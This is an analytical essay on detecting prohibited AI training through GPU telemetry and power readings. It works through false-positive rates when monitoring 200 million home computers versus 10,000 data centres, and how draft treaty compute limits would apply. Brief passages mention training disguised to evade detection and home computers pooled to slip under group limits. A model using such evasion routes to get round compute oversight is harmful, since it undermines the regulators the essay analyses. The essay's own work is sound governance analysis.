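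Training leaves physical traces. Running a finished model sends data through it once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and then an update, which applies those changes. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same text. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update is the easiest part to recognise because it causes a brief dip in the GPU's power draw.

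A single measurement isn't enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 ways of using a GPU without training anything, and measured the ratio of calculations to data moved. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio was in the range typical of training. In many of these cases, a model was classifying images in large batches or reading a prompt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says number formats are unlikely to reliably distinguish training from running a model. It rates watching for changes to the weights in memory as moderately feasible within three years.

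### Accuracy in tests

Rahman and Tajdari therefore used changes in a GPU's readings over time. Their software reads nine measurements that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, such as temperature and power draw, once a second. It turns each 30 seconds of readings into 166 features, including how regularly the power draw rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then uses these features to classify whether the GPU is training a model.

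The test data were 1,404 recorded runs on nine GPU models, three of them made for consumers. The software classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly and detected 98.9% of the training. Its false positive rate was 3.06%, and its precision was 97.4%. These rates imply that about 54% of the windows were training. If only one window in 10,000 were training, as might be the case in people's homes, precision would be 0.3% at the same error rates.

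The paper presents the 98.2% as a result for undisguised activity, but the figure covers nearly all the runs, including 421 in which the researchers had disguised training as something else. Including these runs may have raised f, because software that learns to recognise disguised training will probably flag more harmless activity too. On undisguised activity alone, the paper reports 100% accuracy when the software had already learned from the same GPU models. But only 537 of the runs were harmless, so even if the software flagged none of them, f could be as high as 1 in 180.

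To show that f is below 1 in a million, researchers would need to test about 3 million independent harmless windows without an error. That is 25,000 hours of recordings, and the whole study used 117.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the computer by clamping a probe around the supply cables of one data-centre GPU. Their software used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, running a model and non-AI computing, with 97% accuracy. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The non-AI recordings came from an idle GPU and 24 small routines, such as sorting numbers or copying data. An inspector would have to install the probe, which is feasible in a data centre but impractical in every home.

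An older test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), released data on 3,430 jobs from a supercomputer. The task was to use 60 seconds of GPU readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training, and the best of the paper's own programs was right 93% of the time. Because every job was training a neural network, the test can't show how often other, harmless computing would cause a false alarm.

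### Harmless programs that could look like training

The closest match to home use is the collection by Rahman and Tajdari, but it leaves out much of what people do on a powerful computer:

| Activity | Why it could cause an alarm | Runs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | High load and power draw for hours | None named |
| Video processing and 3D rendering | Repeats similar work, often overnight | 36 |
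| Scientific simulation | Uses much of the same mathematics | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Can run at a steady load for months | 36 |
| Running an AI model | Includes the same forward pass | 352 |
| Small lawful fine-tuning | It is training | Counted as training |

The most serious omission is games, since they are a main reason people own powerful GPUs. The software might easily distinguish games from AI training, but this test doesn't show whether it can.

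The test was harder than real life in one respect, because home computers are idle most of the time and only 34 of the 1,404 runs recorded an idle GPU. If home GPUs are busy 5% of the time and the software never makes a mistake about an idle one, an f of 3.06% while they are busy becomes 0.15% overall. That is still about 1,500 times 1 in a million.

If somebody fine-tunes a small model to write in their own style, a monitoring device that raises an alarm would have correctly detected training. But if the law bans only large training runs, the alarm is still a false positive, and better recognition of training would not prevent it.

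### 200 million devices, tested every hour

Suppose a government tests 200 million home computers once an hour, and that f is 1 in a million per test. Both numbers are assumptions, and the second is far better than anything researchers have demonstrated. A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of false alarms a year is:

**200,000,000 × 8,760 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1.75 million**

If the government instead tests 10,000 registered data centres at the same rate, it gets about 88 false alarms a year. The table shows results for other values of f. The middle column is calculated on the assumption that errors are independent.

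| False positive rate per test (f) | False alarms a year, 200 million devices | Chance that a given device has one | False alarms a year, 10,000 data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06%, as measured | 54 billion | practically 100% | 2.7 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 175 million | 58% | 8,760 |
| 1 in a million | 1.75 million | 0.9% | 88 |
| 1 in 100 million | 17,500 | 0.009% | about 1 |

At the measured rate, each device and each data centre would have a false alarm about every 33 hours. Monitoring data centres would therefore also need much better software or further checks. The figure of 88 false alarms assumes one test per data centre. If the software tested 1,000 GPUs separately in each one, there would be 88,000 false alarms.

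More frequent tests would cause more false alarms too. Rahman and Tajdari's software needs only 30 seconds of readings, so it could test a device 120 times an hour. If f stayed at 1 in a million, testing 200 million devices that often would produce 210 million false alarms a year.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 200 million devices carry out prohibited training for 30 days each, and that the hourly test detects it 99% of the time. These devices would cause about 713,000 alarms, so 29% of all alarms would be correct. But about 1.74 million harmless devices would also have at least one alarm, so only 0.06% of the flagged owners would have done anything prohibited. The devices used for prohibited training would average more than 700 alarms each, while nearly all the harmless devices flagged would have just one. It would therefore make sense to wait for several alarms before acting.

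### A program that runs all night

If errors are independent, waiting for several alarms in a row would eliminate nearly all false alarms. If the chance of one false alarm is f, the chance of k in a row is f to the power of k. With f at 1 in a million, requiring two in a row would reduce 1.75 million false alarms a year to about two. Even at the measured rate of 3.06%, requiring five in a row would leave about 47,000 a year.

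But a program that looks like training in one hourly check will probably still look like it in the next. Suppose all 1.75 million false alarms come from people rendering videos overnight, and each job lasts eight hours and causes eight alarms. There would be 219,000 such jobs a year. Requiring two alarms in a row, or even eight, would clear none of them. Requiring nine would clear them all, but would also miss anybody who trained a model for eight hours at a time, and would still flag a rendering job that ran all weekend.

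The same people would also be flagged repeatedly. If each rendered videos on 200 nights a year, the 219,000 nights would belong to about 1,100 people, far fewer than 1.74 million. But each person would have 1,600 alarms on record, more than twice as many as a device that had trained a prohibited model for a month. Apple's plan to wait for 30 matching photos had a similar weakness when an account contained many photos of one face.

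The operator could clear most of these people at once by listing the rendering program as harmless, just as it could list a lawful model file. But this wouldn't help a scientist who wrote her own simulation.

### What proposed limits on training cover

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and where Rahman also works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would limit the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would also require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPUs into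 monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. With the draft's assumptions about speed, this gives the following times for reaching each limit:

| Total computation | What the draft requires above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7 days | 1 to 3 years |
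| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that predate the treaty | 73 days | 10 to 32 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all | 2 years | 96 to 320 years |

An ordinary owner is therefore very unlikely to break these rules by accident. MIRI says it chose the limits to exclude "most household and personal use". The draft lets people keep smaller groups of chips outside monitored facilities, as long as they don't use them for prohibited training or combine them into a larger group.

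Other texts also focus on large computing facilities, and none proposes testing everybody's home computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to enforce such treaties, excludes consumer GPUs and leaves open whether they could be used to break the rules. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also bans AI development above a limit on computing power. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's highest limit, until the government rescinded it in January 2025.

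### The case for monitoring small hardware too

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continues, a government would have to lower the limit of 16 H100s just as fast to keep the same control over what people can train. The limit would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years and an ordinary home computer after three and a half to four and a half.

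People could also combine their computers. By MIRI's comparison, 48 to 160 home computers have the capacity of 16 H100s. A thousand home computers could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in one to four months if they lost no time exchanging data, but they would lose a lot of time over home internet connections. The draft treaty counts computers that work together as one group, but a government that doesn't monitor them might never learn that the group exists.

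Scher and colleagues accept that home computers would eventually become dangerous if this progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". Their draft would instead restrict research that makes training much cheaper or spreads it over many small sites, and would have governments watch chip sales. These measures also have drawbacks, including interviews with researchers and checks on where they work, but they affect far fewer people than monitoring home computers would.

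The error rates support monitoring data centres rather than devices. Monitoring 200 million devices instead of 10,000 data centres would require 20,000 times as many tests. To keep false alarms at 88 a year, the false positive rate, f, would have to fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 20 billion. Someone who believes that a single prohibited model could kill everyone might reasonably accept 1.75 million false alarms a year. But at the error rates measured so far, there would be billions, and investigators would have little chance of finding the real cases among them.

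Investigators could reduce false alarms by looking for groups of computers and ignoring isolated alarms, because a thousand computers training one model would set off alarms at the same time and exchange data with each other. But an online game also keeps thousands of GPUs busy at the same time while the players' computers exchange data. This method would also require the government to have records of which computers communicate with each other.

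Training may also become harder to recognise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests detecting it in large data centres by looking for many chips that run steadily near full speed and communicate in particular patterns. A single home GPU wouldn't show most of these signs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may come to look more alike. If personal assistants began to fine-tune themselves every night on their owners' messages, nearly every device would be training a model lawfully, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of a violation.

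### Checking an alarm

Inspectors would have plenty to check in a monitored data centre. MIRI's draft requires operators to submit their code, data and an estimate of total computation before any training run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors can also ask operators to declare what their chips are doing, then repeat some of the work themselves to check the declaration. If each of the 88 false alarms took an inspector a week, two or three inspectors could handle them all.

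Reviewing 1.75 million false alarms from home computers, at an hour each, would take about 1,100 full-time reviewers. They would also have less information, because home users don't declare what they are running. The program's name would settle many cases, if the reviewer could trust it. For an unknown program, the reviewer might have to read its code and the files it was using, including any private documents.

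The evidence can also disappear. A flagged photo or model file is still there the next day, but a program may have finished long before anyone investigates the alarm. An owner who was playing a game at three in the morning may have no way to prove it. The device could log every program and when it ran, which would help clear innocent people but also reveal when each owner worked, played and slept.

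Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method preserves privacy because it never reads a model's weights or training data. That makes it much less intrusive than opening files. But Tang and colleagues used similar readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a computer was training, so the readings can reveal more than whether training is happening. Nobody has tested how well such readings would identify the games or other programs people use at home.
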